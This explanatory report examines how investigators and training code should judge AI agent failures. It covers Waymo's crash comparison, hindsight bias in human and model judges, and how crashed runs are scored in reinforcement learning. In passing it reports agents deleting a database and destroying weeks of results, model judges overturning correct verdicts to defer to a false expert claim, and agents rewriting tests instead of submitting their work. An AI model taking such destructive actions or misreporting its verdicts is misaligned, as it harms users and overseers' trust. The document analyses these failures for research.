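The table assumes that she appears at the same distance each time. If the comparison starts when she appears, both drivers are going 17 mph and the car does much better than the human. If it starts when the car enters 24th Street, the human can choose a speed, and a human who chose 13 mph would not have hit her. Waymo's figure can't show whether a careful driver would have chosen 13 mph, because the model apparently starts at the car's speed.

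That choice is debatable. The queue, the children and the crossing guard were warnings, like the strike notice in the shop's case, but 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit at the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, because a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. But this car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating in the zone. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in that zone. A record of how fast attentive drivers pass that school at 8:30 would be more useful than either limit.

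The comparison could start even earlier, with the decision to send a car to the school gate at drop-off time. That decision is partly the company's, so a mistake there might be a deployment fault.

Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The regulator has opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

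Waymo has also introduced a newer reference driver, ReD, which it says can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict, the ability at issue in Santa Monica. But in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) tested the model behind ReD in three scenarios, all involving another vehicle. A match with human reactions to a braking car is weak evidence about how slowly a careful person drives past a school. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that virtual tests of automated cars concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't assess driving as a whole.

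### A reference for software agents

For a software agent, the foreseeability half of the test is mostly a matter of counting faults. A company that logs its agents' tool calls can measure how often a call times out or returns an incomplete table. By the same rule of thumb as for driving hours, it would need about 10,000 calls to set a limit at one fault in 10,000. Deciding whose performance should count as careful is harder.

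A skilled professional is the closest equivalent of the attentive driver, and would often do the work if the agent didn't. Researchers could restore a system to its state just before an agent deleted a database, give the same task to 20 engineers among other routine jobs, and count how many check for a backup first. The engineers must not know that anything went wrong. In one of the driving studies that Schumann and colleagues used, participants met a similar conflict three times, and their reactions changed once they expected it, so the researchers kept only the first responses.

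Studies of run records give indirect evidence about professionals. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on where agents first went wrong, but recognising a mistake in someone else's log is easier than avoiding it while doing the work. A professional may also be too lenient a standard for some tasks. Few human buyers would read every port announcement before placing an order, but an agent can do it in seconds.

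Another model is easier to test, because researchers can run it hundreds of times from the same state, but the result depends on which model they choose. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests with injected tool faults, the strongest agent recovered in about two-thirds of runs and the weakest in fewer than a fifth. Under the 50% rule from the driving study, a typical fault would be preventable if the strongest agent were the reference and unpreventable if the weakest were. The standard would also rise with each new release, so an investigator should use a model that was available at the time of the failure. Even then, models with similar training may all make the same mistake, and the rule would class that mistake as unpreventable whichever of them was the reference.

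The same model with more time gives a better idea of what this particular agent could have done. Two experiments come close to testing this. Canale and Soulis's repairs made an agent read what it had skipped, and Sethi and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to make an agent declare whether a retrieval had worked. Neither simply gave the agent more time to think, but in both cases the model did better without new training.

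Investigators have to fix the amount of extra thinking time in advance, because allowing unlimited thinking could make many failures look avoidable. In one of Schumann and colleagues' scenarios, an oncoming car swerves directly towards the driver, and most human participants crashed. The simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs. When it could consider ten times as many manoeuvres, the rate fell to 51.6%, almost low enough to count the collision as preventable.

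It makes sense to compare the agent with both the professional and the slower copy of itself. If both avoid the failure, the agent probably misjudged. If the professional avoids it and the slower copy doesn't, the agent may have lacked the ability, and whoever gave it the task may be at fault. If neither avoids it, a shock becomes more plausible, provided the comparison started early enough. By the time the shop's delivery failed to arrive, no buyer could do anything about the strike. A comparison that starts just before the order, with only the pages the agent had opened, tests how well the agent used what it knew. A comparison that tests whether the agent should have found the notice has to start before the agent decides what to read.

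## How does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

Investigators usually start after a failure, so they know how the run ended before they ask what the agent should have expected. That knowledge can distort their verdict. Hindsight bias makes the failure seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision seem worse even if their estimate of the odds hasn't changed.

### Two separate biases

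Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Participants read a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible results. One group read only the passage, while each of the other groups was also told that a different one of the four results had happened. On average, people who weren't told a result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The other three results also seemed more likely to people who were told they had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

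Baron and Hershey varied the outcome of a decision while keeping the odds fixed. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants had all the relevant information the doctor had, but they rated the decision higher if the patient survived than if he died. When asked, most participants thought outcomes should not affect such ratings.

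In the shop's case, the two biases would affect different parts of the calculation. Suppose there was no strike notice, so the chance of a missed delivery was 5%, but an investigator with hindsight bias puts it at 20% because they know about the strike. Ordering from one supplier then seems to cost 1,700 on average, compared with 1,080 for ordering from two, so the apparent misjudgment grows from 80 to 620. Reliable odds would correct that error, but an investigator with outcome bias might accept the 5% and the 80 and still call the order reckless because the shop lost 4,900.

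### The drawbridge at Duluth

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether people can judge a precaution by what was known beforehand, as negligence law requires. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour tape about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Hiring an operator to watch it in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year. If ice or debris got caught underneath and nobody raised the bridge, a flood could do $1 million of damage. So the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

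One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors in a lawsuit. They learned that the city had not hired anyone, and that in the first winter a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The six witnesses gave almost identical testimony in both versions.

| Group | Wanted the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
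| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors with an instruction to resist hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Overall, 57% of the jurors condemned a choice that three-quarters of the committee had made. The jurors also estimated a higher annual risk than the committee did.

The difference alone doesn't show which group was right, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred. But the testimony supports the committee's judgment. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

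The special instruction reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. It made no measurable difference, but with about 25 people in each group, a reduction of as much as 29 percentage points remains possible. Earlier research supports the conclusion that the instruction didn't work, since warnings, rewards and appeals to try harder had all failed. Experiments that made people write down reasons why another outcome could have occurred were more successful, though they reduced the bias without removing it. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their participants never tried to imagine other outcomes.

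Knowing the outcome can also sway professional judges. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites an experiment in which administrative law judges considered a store's detention of a Black teenager. The judges were more likely to find that the store had acted improperly if he turned out to have no stolen goods.

### Language models that know the ending

With language models, an experimenter can put each question to a fresh copy that has never seen the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. Some copies forecast how likely a result was. Others were told that it had happened, then asked to work out what the forecast would have been. Half of the prompts for this second task also told the model to ignore the outcome and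 judge from the situation alone.

The table shows how far the reconstructed forecasts differed from the real ones, in percentage points. The last column adds two of the averages Jhang reports.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
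| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, no model showed hindsight bias on average, and five of the six gave estimates slightly below their real forecasts. Jhang does not identify the reason. The models may have overcorrected, or they may already have known the situations, which come from a public dataset.

Without the instruction, three models raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points. Some of this increase is probably not bias, because a model that took the question to be about what had happened would be right to give a high probability. Jhang also told fresh copies of the models the result and asked how likely it was. GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100%, whereas Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort Gemini averaged about 75%. These two models, which the outcome influenced least in the table, gave it too little weight when it should have made them certain.

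The instruction to set the outcome aside also worked less well with a different answer format. When gpt-oss-120b had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its reconstructed forecasts were still 6.2 points too high. Anyone who uses a model as an investigator should therefore test the exact prompt they plan to use. The situations in this experiment were also short and contained no agents, so it is unclear how well a model could disregard the last hundred steps of a run record.

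In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on agents' runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. The models scored individual actions from 0 to 1 on whether they had helped to achieve the goal. They scored each action first after seeing the run only up to that action, and then after seeing the whole run with the success label hidden.

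One judge, a model called JEV, raised its average score for the actions under test from 0.41 to 0.59 after seeing the whole run. The other five judges' averages also rose. All of these runs had succeeded, so outcome bias could explain the increases, but JEV's scores for single actions suggest a better explanation. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet.

| Action | Run shown up to the action | Whole run shown |
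|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

JEV gave more credit to the useful steps and less to the premature one. If it had simply rewarded everything in a successful run, the first two scores would have risen as well. Hindsight was useful here, but it mostly made up for a weakness in the judge. The goal called for a heated mug from the beginning, so a careful judge would have seen the point of opening the microwave without reading further.

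The wording of the question affected how much the ending influenced the scores. In a larger set of runs, JEV again saw each run from start to finish. When Liu and colleagues asked whether an action had helped, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked how likely the task was to succeed after the action, the difference was only 0.05, because the known ending suggested the same answer for every step. With the first question, they also warned JEV that "later failure does not erase earlier useful progress".

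But an action can be a good decision even if it doesn't help. If the shop's agent orders from two suppliers and the first one delivers, the second order turns out to be unnecessary, but it was still sensible insurance. Such scores are better suited to giving credit than to assigning blame. The comparison between partial and complete runs also covers only successes, so it doesn't show whether seeing a failure makes judges too harsh.

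### A false report of the result

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether an agent had completed its task. The models could inspect files, query databases and run code to check the facts. The researchers recorded each model's majority verdict over three attempts, then repeated the test with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

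The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. In one run, an agent moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but then failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it.

This shift is bias, because the note contained no evidence about the run. Brown and colleagues attribute 67% and 75% of the wrong reversals by the study's two Claude models to deference, meaning that the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion but then abandoned it. A panel of three language models made these classifications, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the two Claude judges. The Claude models also reversed themselves more often in runs they investigated for longer, though those runs may have been harder. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about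 one in ten correct verdicts.

In four of the five datasets, false claims of failure misled the judges more than false claims of success did. This is a problem for postmortems, which nearly always begin with a report that something failed. Unlike the notes in the experiment, these reports are usually true, so a judge deciding whether the task failed should take them into account. But they don't show that the agent decided badly, and Brown and colleagues did not ask their judges whether it had.

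### When the outcome is evidence

*Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts are often too quick to disregard outcomes. It begins with a police officer who shot a driver during a stop. The officer said the driver had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon, but a search of the body found none. A majority of the appeals court considered the lack of a weapon irrelevant, because the officer could not have known about it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. An unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the outcome is evidence about what the officer saw.

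The general argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how new evidence should change a probability. The rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome usually has a ratio above 1 for the claim that the decision was bad.

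Suppose the shop's investigator doesn't yet know whether a strike notice was public when the agent placed its order, and puts the chance that it was at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A delivery fails 40% of the time after a notice and 5% of the time without one, so the likelihood ratio for a missed delivery is 8. Learning that the delivery was missed raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

The missed delivery is therefore a good reason to search the port's archive. If the investigator finds the notice, the risk was 40%; if there was no notice, it was 5%. After the search, the missed delivery provides no further evidence about the quality of the agent's order, because the order did not affect whether the supplier delivered.

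*Hindsight Evidence* similarly argues that an outcome can help establish the circumstances of a decision but is irrelevant to judging the decision once those circumstances are known. If the dispute is about whether a person estimated a risk reasonably, the outcome counts as evidence only if it suggests that the estimate was wrong and the error suggests that the estimate was unreasonable.

The second condition can easily fail. Suppose the 5% came from one missed delivery in the supplier's last 20. After the strike, the record is two missed deliveries in 21, or 9.5%. The agent should use 9.5% for its next order, but it could not have known that figure when it placed this one.

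The Duluth jurors were in a similar position. A juror might think that annual flood risks of 5% and 15% are equally likely, which averages 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as probable under the higher risk, so it should raise the average to 12.5%, enough to justify the operator. This is sound reasoning about the river, but it gives the wrong answer to the court's question, which was about the information available when the city made its decision. The jurors had heard essentially the same testimony as the committee.

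Investigators can also count an outcome twice. *Hindsight Evidence* describes an imaginary world in which half of all decisions are bad, and a bad outcome follows 75% of the bad decisions and 25% of the good ones. Someone who learns of a bad outcome should raise the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%. But an investigator may know from past postmortems that 75% of failures involved a bad decision. That figure already accounts for the failure, and updating it again for the same failure would give 90%, which is too high.

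### Reviewing a decision without the ending

The most direct remedy is to show reviewers the record only up to the decision. The planning committee in Duluth in effect did a blinded review, and its members were less than half as likely as the jurors to want the precaution. Courts would find this hard to copy, because jurors know from the lawsuit that something went wrong. Some scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors consider negligence before they learn the outcome, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that anyone could keep a jury completely unaware of the accident. But an investigator with a run record can cut the log at the decision and give the earlier part to a fresh copy of a model or to someone new to the case.

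Cutting the log is safer than telling a judge to ignore what it has read. Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the false expert, and none worked completely.

| Protection | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
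| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every verdict of failure | 16% | 29% |

The last column exists because the note always contradicted the judge, so it happened to be right whenever the judge was wrong. The one-line warning prevented most of the damage but also more than half of the corrections. On these figures, the warning improves overall accuracy only if the judge alone would be right more than about 58% of the time. About a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so Brown and colleagues prefer judges that test an outside claim to judges that ignore it.

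Blinding can also cause a reviewer to miss a mistake. When JEV saw the run only up to the action, it gave the premature move with the cold mug a score of 0.79. A reviewer who doesn't understand the task well may need to see the consequences to recognise a mistake. As a compromise, a blinded reviewer could record a verdict before a second person reads the whole run. The second person could change the verdict only by pointing to something the agent knew or should have found out. None of these experiments tested that combination.

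A reviewer can also infer the outcome from where the log stops. If it stops just before an agent deletes a folder, the reviewer will guess that the deletion was the problem. An investigator could hide this clue by also asking about several ordinary decisions from the same run.

Another remedy is to ask for probabilities before revealing the result. Jhang's forecasts came from copies that had not seen the outcome, so hindsight could not affect them. An investigator can get such a forecast from a model long after a failure. However, Duluth participants who wanted the operator put the annual risk at about 16% on average in the committee and 18% in the jury, while the others put it at about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some may have decided first and then chosen a number above or below 10% to match. So reviewers should give their probabilities before they learn which figure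 would justify the precaution. They should also record a verdict before they learn the outcome, because the people in Baron and Hershey's experiment knew the odds and still let the outcome influence their ratings.

The third remedy is to mix successful runs in with the failures. Reviewers who receive only failures can infer how a cut log ends. Successful runs also contain mistakes that a postmortem would never examine, like that of the agent that cleared a full disk and destroyed weeks of experimental results. The experiments described here don't measure how much mixing reduces the bias, and the evidence for including successes is indirect, such as the judge in Mohammadi's tests that flagged clean runs as often as faulty ones.

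Organisations could measure their own reviewers' bias by repeating Baron and Hershey's design with agent logs. They would write a good ending and a bad ending for the same decision and give each version to different people. Any difference in how often reviewers find a misjudgment, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the ending. About 30 reviewers per version would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Duluth, but detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take nearly 400 per version. Few organisations have that many human reviewers. They could run a model judge hundreds of times, but that would measure only that model's bias.

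## How does training code decide which failures count against the agent?

Someone reviewing a single failure has time to cut the log at the decision to hide the outcome, but training code has to work much faster. In the main experiment of *Explore More, Drift Less*, an agent made 2,880 attempts at tasks before each update to its model, and software had to decide which of the failed attempts counted against it. Such software checks for signs that the infrastructure broke and removes the affected runs from training, a step known as quarantine. It doesn't test whether the agent's decisions were reasonable.

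### Scoring a group of runs

In a common form of reinforcement learning from outcomes, the agent attempts the same task several times. An automatic checker gives a run a reward of 1 if the final state passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The code then compares each run with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The group average replaces the policy's expected return. The update makes the words the agent wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

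If k of n runs succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)). If all runs succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from their rewards.

A false zero therefore lowers the score of the run that received it and shifts the average that the code uses to score all the other runs.

### The agent's faults and the server's

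The agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* writes and runs Python code in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Several runs share each server process. The quarantine rule sorts the ways a run can break down.

| Charged to the agent and scored 0 | Charged to the server and removed |
|---|---|
| The run times out because of an infinite loop or a pathological pattern of API calls | A server process crashes or stops responding |
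| The run's own code uses up its memory | Another run on the same process uses up the memory |
| The agent's requests corrupt the state of its own run only | Corruption spreads from one run to another |
| | A request fails in the infrastructure |

The second row shows that two runs can end with the same out-of-memory error but belong in different columns, depending on which run had claimed the memory.

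The serving layer, the software that hosts the simulated apps, decides which failures count against the agent. It removes a run only if it attributes the fault to itself, and all other failures count. The paper describes this attribution as a heuristic and reports no known way to make it exact when an agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes. If a crash caused by the agent is attributed to the serving layer, the run is removed and the group looks better than it was. The opposite error adds a false zero to the group.

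The rule only roughly tests whether a fault was exogenous, and it ignores whether the fault was foreseeable. A crash that happens every day therefore excuses the agent as fully as one nobody had seen before. This is reasonable for most server crashes, because the agent could not have done anything about them. But the rule also counts some unforeseeable failures against the agent, such as when a correct command triggers an unknown bug within its own run.

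### One crash in a group of eight

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and acts well enough to succeed in four of the runs. In one of those four, the server crashes just before the agent finishes. The table shows the advantages under several ways of treating the crashed run.

| Treatment of the crashed run | Each success | Each failure | Crashed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, for comparison | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
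| Score it as a failure | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Remove it before scoring | +1.15 | −0.87 | None |
| Score it as a failure, then mask it | +1.29 | −0.77 | None |
| Give it the average reward of the other seven | +1.23 | −0.93 | 0.00 |
| Give it a reward of −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |

If the code scores the crash as a failure, the update discourages everything the agent did in a good run. If the code quarantines the run first, the update uses only the remaining three successes and four failures.

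The advantages after quarantine still differ from +1 and −1, but they are not systematically biased. The crash could just as easily have hit one of the four runs that deserved to fail, and quarantine would then have left four successes and three failures, with advantages of +0.87 and −1.15. Scoring crashes as failures, by contrast, biases the results against the agent, because a good run that crashes counts as a failure while a bad run's score stays the same.

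Masking means leaving a run out of the update. If the code masks the crashed run only after scoring, the run's own advantage of −0.77 is removed, but its false zero has already lowered the group average. The three successes get more credit than they should, and the four failures get a smaller penalty than they should. The remaining advantages add up to +0.77 instead of zero, so the update is biased towards reinforcing whatever the agent did in the surviving runs, good or bad.

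The error is clearest when the other seven runs all succeed. If the code removes the crashed run before scoring, all seven get an advantage of zero, because there is nothing to learn from comparing them. If the code masks the crashed run after scoring, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 for beating a run that was never graded. *Explore More, Drift Less* removes runs before scoring for this reason.

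### From 47 to 74

The evidence that the serving layer matters comes from an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. Before the researchers stabilised the layer, training runs levelled off near 47% of tasks completed because of what the paper calls "silent environment corruption". Similar runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards, under the same evaluation. By comparison, the largest loss in the paper's ablations, which retrained the agent with one setting changed at a time, was 17.4 points.

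The quarantine rule may have contributed only a small part of that improvement. The researchers also capped each process's memory, restarted unhealthy processes and isolated runs from one another, and they could not separate the benefit of fewer false zeros from that of fewer lost runs. If much of the corruption went undetected, isolation probably accounted for a good deal of the improvement, because a quarantine rule can only remove runs with known faults.

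They also didn't log how many runs they quarantined, so nobody can tell whether the rule affected one run in ten or one in ten thousand. They didn't retrain the agent with every quarantined run scored as a failure either, though they say this experiment would put an upper limit on the effect of removing runs. They did record that no runs were lost to aborted text generation by the model, but that record doesn't cover crashes in the simulated apps.

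Counting exclusions should not be difficult. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of another language model, in which the system logs a reason for every unsuccessful run and excludes runs that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half of a group remains valid, the system copies valid runs to restore the group to full size. Otherwise, it discards the group.

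The advantages after copying depend on which run the code happens to copy. In the group of eight, copying a success would return them to +1 and −1. Copying a failure would return them to +1.29 and −0.77, the same values the false zero produced, although the extra penalty would at least fall on a run that had really failed.

### A closed list of errors

In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a list of infrastructure errors rather than relying on the server to report that it was at fault. Their model, iCoder-27B, writes hardware designs and programs for graphics processors. Compilers and simulators check its work, but these tools can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. In one case, a test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's design.

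Only errors on a fixed list count as infrastructure failures. The system retries a run that hits one, and if there is still no verdict, it records a reward of −1. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so −1 can only mean "unjudged". The code excludes the run from the update and from the group's average and standard deviation. Any other execution failure counts against the model.

Yang and colleagues explain why two simpler treatments fail, and both appear in the table above. Giving an unjudged run the group's average reward seems neutral, but it makes the rewards look less spread out than they are, which inflates the other runs' advantages. In the group of eight, this inflates them by about 7%. Treating the −1 as an ordinary reward is much worse, because the crashed run then gets by far the largest penalty in the group. (Their formula for the standard deviation is slightly different, which changes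 the figures but not the pattern.)

They also point out that scoring every fault as zero hides the fault. If the simulator for one type of task is broken, the model will do poorly on that type, and the developers may conclude that the model lacks the ability. The system therefore stops training if too many runs remain unjudged.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI agent running in Codex, made many of these decisions about another AI system's failures. Human experts had required that an infrastructure failure never count as a verdict on the code, and they supplied the general scheme of retrying and masking. Within those limits, the agent decided which failures belonged on the list.

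A list of error types is easier to audit than a server's decision, but it can't always identify the cause of a failure. Yang and colleagues mention simulation timeouts among the faults that can prevent a verdict. A slow machine can cause a timeout, but so can a hardware design that never finishes its calculation. If the list covers every timeout, the agent won't be penalized for such a design, however often the system retries it.

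Infrastructure can also produce false successes, which a search through failed runs won't find. In Yang and colleagues' early tests, some test programs stopped before completing their checks, and the code treated the lack of an error message as a pass. They now require an explicit pass. The grader in *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, sometimes applied the reference solution itself, at a rate of 2.5% before the developers fixed it. If that happens to every run in a group, all the advantages are zero and the only harm is wasted computing, but if it happens to only some of them, the update rewards bad work.

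### Runs that reach a limit

Developers also disagree about runs that exceed a limit on turns, tokens or time. The infrastructure cuts these runs off, but it does so because the agent hasn't finished.

| Training system | Treatment of a run that reaches a limit |
|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, everyday apps | 0 for a loop that hits the turn limit, the same as a wrong answer |
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, software repair | −0.2 for a timeout, compared with 0 for a wrong patch |
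| *SWE-Master* | Half the normal reward if the unfinished work passes the tests |
| *SynPlanResearch-R1* | −0.2 when scoring the group, but masked from the update |

The last rule comes from *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching the web. About 10% to 15% of its runs reached a limit without a final answer. It scores these runs before masking them, the order that causes trouble in the crash example.

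That order is easier to defend here. A crashed run's zero contains no information about the agent, but a run that goes over the limit results from the agent's own actions, so it belongs in the average. Masking then keeps the individual steps from being penalized, since many of them may have been sensible searches. The surviving runs still get too much credit in total, as in the group of eight.

When Zeng and colleagues counted the unfinished runs as negative examples, scores fell modestly on all four measures they report, by 0.013 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

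*SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, gives a reason why punishing runs that reach a limit can be a mistake. Early in training, about 20% of runs reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and changing tests instead of submitting its repair. When the researchers tested the unsubmitted work, about 24.3% of these runs had already solved the problem. Scoring them all as zero lowered the average reward and eventually made training collapse. When a run reaches a limit, the system now submits the agent's existing work and gives half credit if it solves the problem.

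Whether reaching a limit is a misjudgment depends partly on whether the agent knew about the limit. *SWE-Master* tells the agent after every turn how many turns remain, so an agent that keeps testing until the last turn has ignored a clear warning. Zeng and colleagues' prompt doesn't mention their eight-turn limit. Their agents had less chance to plan for it, which is another reason for the milder treatment.

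*SWE-Master* excludes a run if a real infrastructure fault stops its container, the isolated environment where the agent works, from starting. The published formula also gives such a run a reward of 0, and anyone who reuses the formula has to keep that zero out of the average. This matters particularly because each group has only four runs and the code compares each run with the other three, so a false zero in place of a success would lower the others' baseline by a third.

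### Restoring a run instead of removing it

Quarantine prevents a false penalty, but it can't recover what the agent would have learned from a successful run. The loss is greatest on hard tasks. If only one run in eight succeeds, that run gets an advantage of +2.65 and dominates the update. If it crashes instead, quarantine leaves seven failures, and the agent learns nothing from the task in that round.

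Long runs are also more likely to be quarantined. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a training system with a probability of 0.5%, and about 9% of runs were affected. This fits runs of about 19 steps, if every step carried the same risk. At that rate, a fault would hit about 5% of ten-step runs and 22% of fifty-step runs. If the agent needs long runs to solve the hardest tasks, quarantine will remove a disproportionate share of its best work, even though every fault is exogenous.

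Belayer, which Zhou and colleagues built, restores an interrupted run from a saved copy of the container's files, its running processes and the model's context. All three must come from the same moment, as in the counterfactual reruns. The system then lets the agent choose its next actions afresh instead of repeating the old ones exactly, because an action's effect may depend on something that has since changed, such as the time.

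Saving a copy means freezing the container, so Belayer tries to do it while the model is writing its next response and the container is idle anyway. It saves a copy when

probability of a failure × work that would be lost ≥ expected delay from saving

This has the same form as the Hand formula for negligence, with the delay as the burden of the precaution.

In experiments with a 1% chance of a container failure at each step, restarting failed runs from the beginning increased the time needed to collect a batch by 48.7% on average, while restoring them with Belayer increased it by 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues separately tested correctness by interrupting scripted sequences of actions at arbitrary moments. All 593 interrupted sequences ended in the same state as an undisturbed one, although 63 had to start again because no copy was ready. Each script had only six actions, so the test shows that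 the mechanism works but not how it handles everything an agent might do.

In the group of eight, a restored run would be scored on its own result. If it then succeeded, the advantages would be +1 and −1, as if the crash had never happened. But somebody would still have to decide which crashes to repair. If the agent's own code used up the memory, restoring the container would give the agent an undeserved second chance.

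Belayer handles only faults that stop a run and that the system detects, so it doesn't cover silent corruption, the problem that *Explore More, Drift Less* reports. It also can't undo changes to outside services. Neither restoring nor quarantine is certain to help when the agent mistakes a fault for part of its task. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, an injected out-of-memory error reached the agent as an ordinary message. The agent took it for a memory problem in the program it was working on, changed its next action and didn't find the real bug.

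Such a run can end normally and get a normal score of zero. To treat it fairly, the code would have to find the fault inside the run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a step in this direction. Its rules can exclude a single turn from the update, and they drop larger parts of a run only when all of the model's turns in them have been excluded. But excluding the turn with the false error wouldn't settle how to score the later turns, in which the agent acted on it. None of these rules tests the agent's judgment by checking whether it should have recognised the error as an infrastructure fault.

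## What does an agent learn from a wrong label?

Training code can mislabel a failed run in two ways. It can label a shock as a misjudgment, so that a good run scores zero, or it can label a misjudgment as a shock and remove the run from training. The first error often just slows learning, but the second can make the agent prefer the worse of two actions, and more training won't correct that.

### Blaming the agent for a shock

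Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, but a server crash ruins 10% of runs, whichever action the agent takes. If the code scores every crashed run as a failure, the success rates fall to 81% and 72%. The better action still ranks first because the crashes multiply both rates by 0.9.

Keeping the crashed runs shrinks the gap between the actions from 10 points to 9 and makes the results vary more, so it takes about 75% more runs to tell the actions apart with the same confidence. If the code removed the crashed runs, it would take only 11% more runs.

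In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) prove a related result for rewards that are the sum of two parts. If one part depends on the agent and the other only on outside events, the best policy for the agent's part is also the best for the total. Their example is a mobile network whose performance depends heavily on how many customers are using it. The controller can't change that number, but it needs many trials to average out the variation. A crash that wipes out a success doesn't quite fit the theorem, because the loss depends on the action, at 9 points for the better one and 8 for the worse.

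Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a whole course of training with random labelling errors. The result depends on

J = 1 − (share of good runs labelled as failures) − (share of bad runs labelled as successes).

Training makes good runs more common if J is positive and less common if it is negative. If J is zero, the agent learns nothing. If crashes affect 10% of runs and are counted as failures, J is still 0.9, but the false zeros matter more as the agent improves. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of bad runs to a quarter with perfect labels, but only to half with a constant rate of false zeros.

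Developers also have limited time, so an agent that learns more slowly usually ends up worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward labels, including one in which Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python. The model scored 20.8 with clean labels and 16.0 when J was 0.3 and most of the errors were false failures. In another study in the review, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of its labels were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

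The spread of the errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the labels in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of clean training, whereas flipping 10% of individual labels lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. These flips changed labels in both directions, but a similar pattern seems likely for crashes, because a crash that makes every run in a group fail has no effect on the update.

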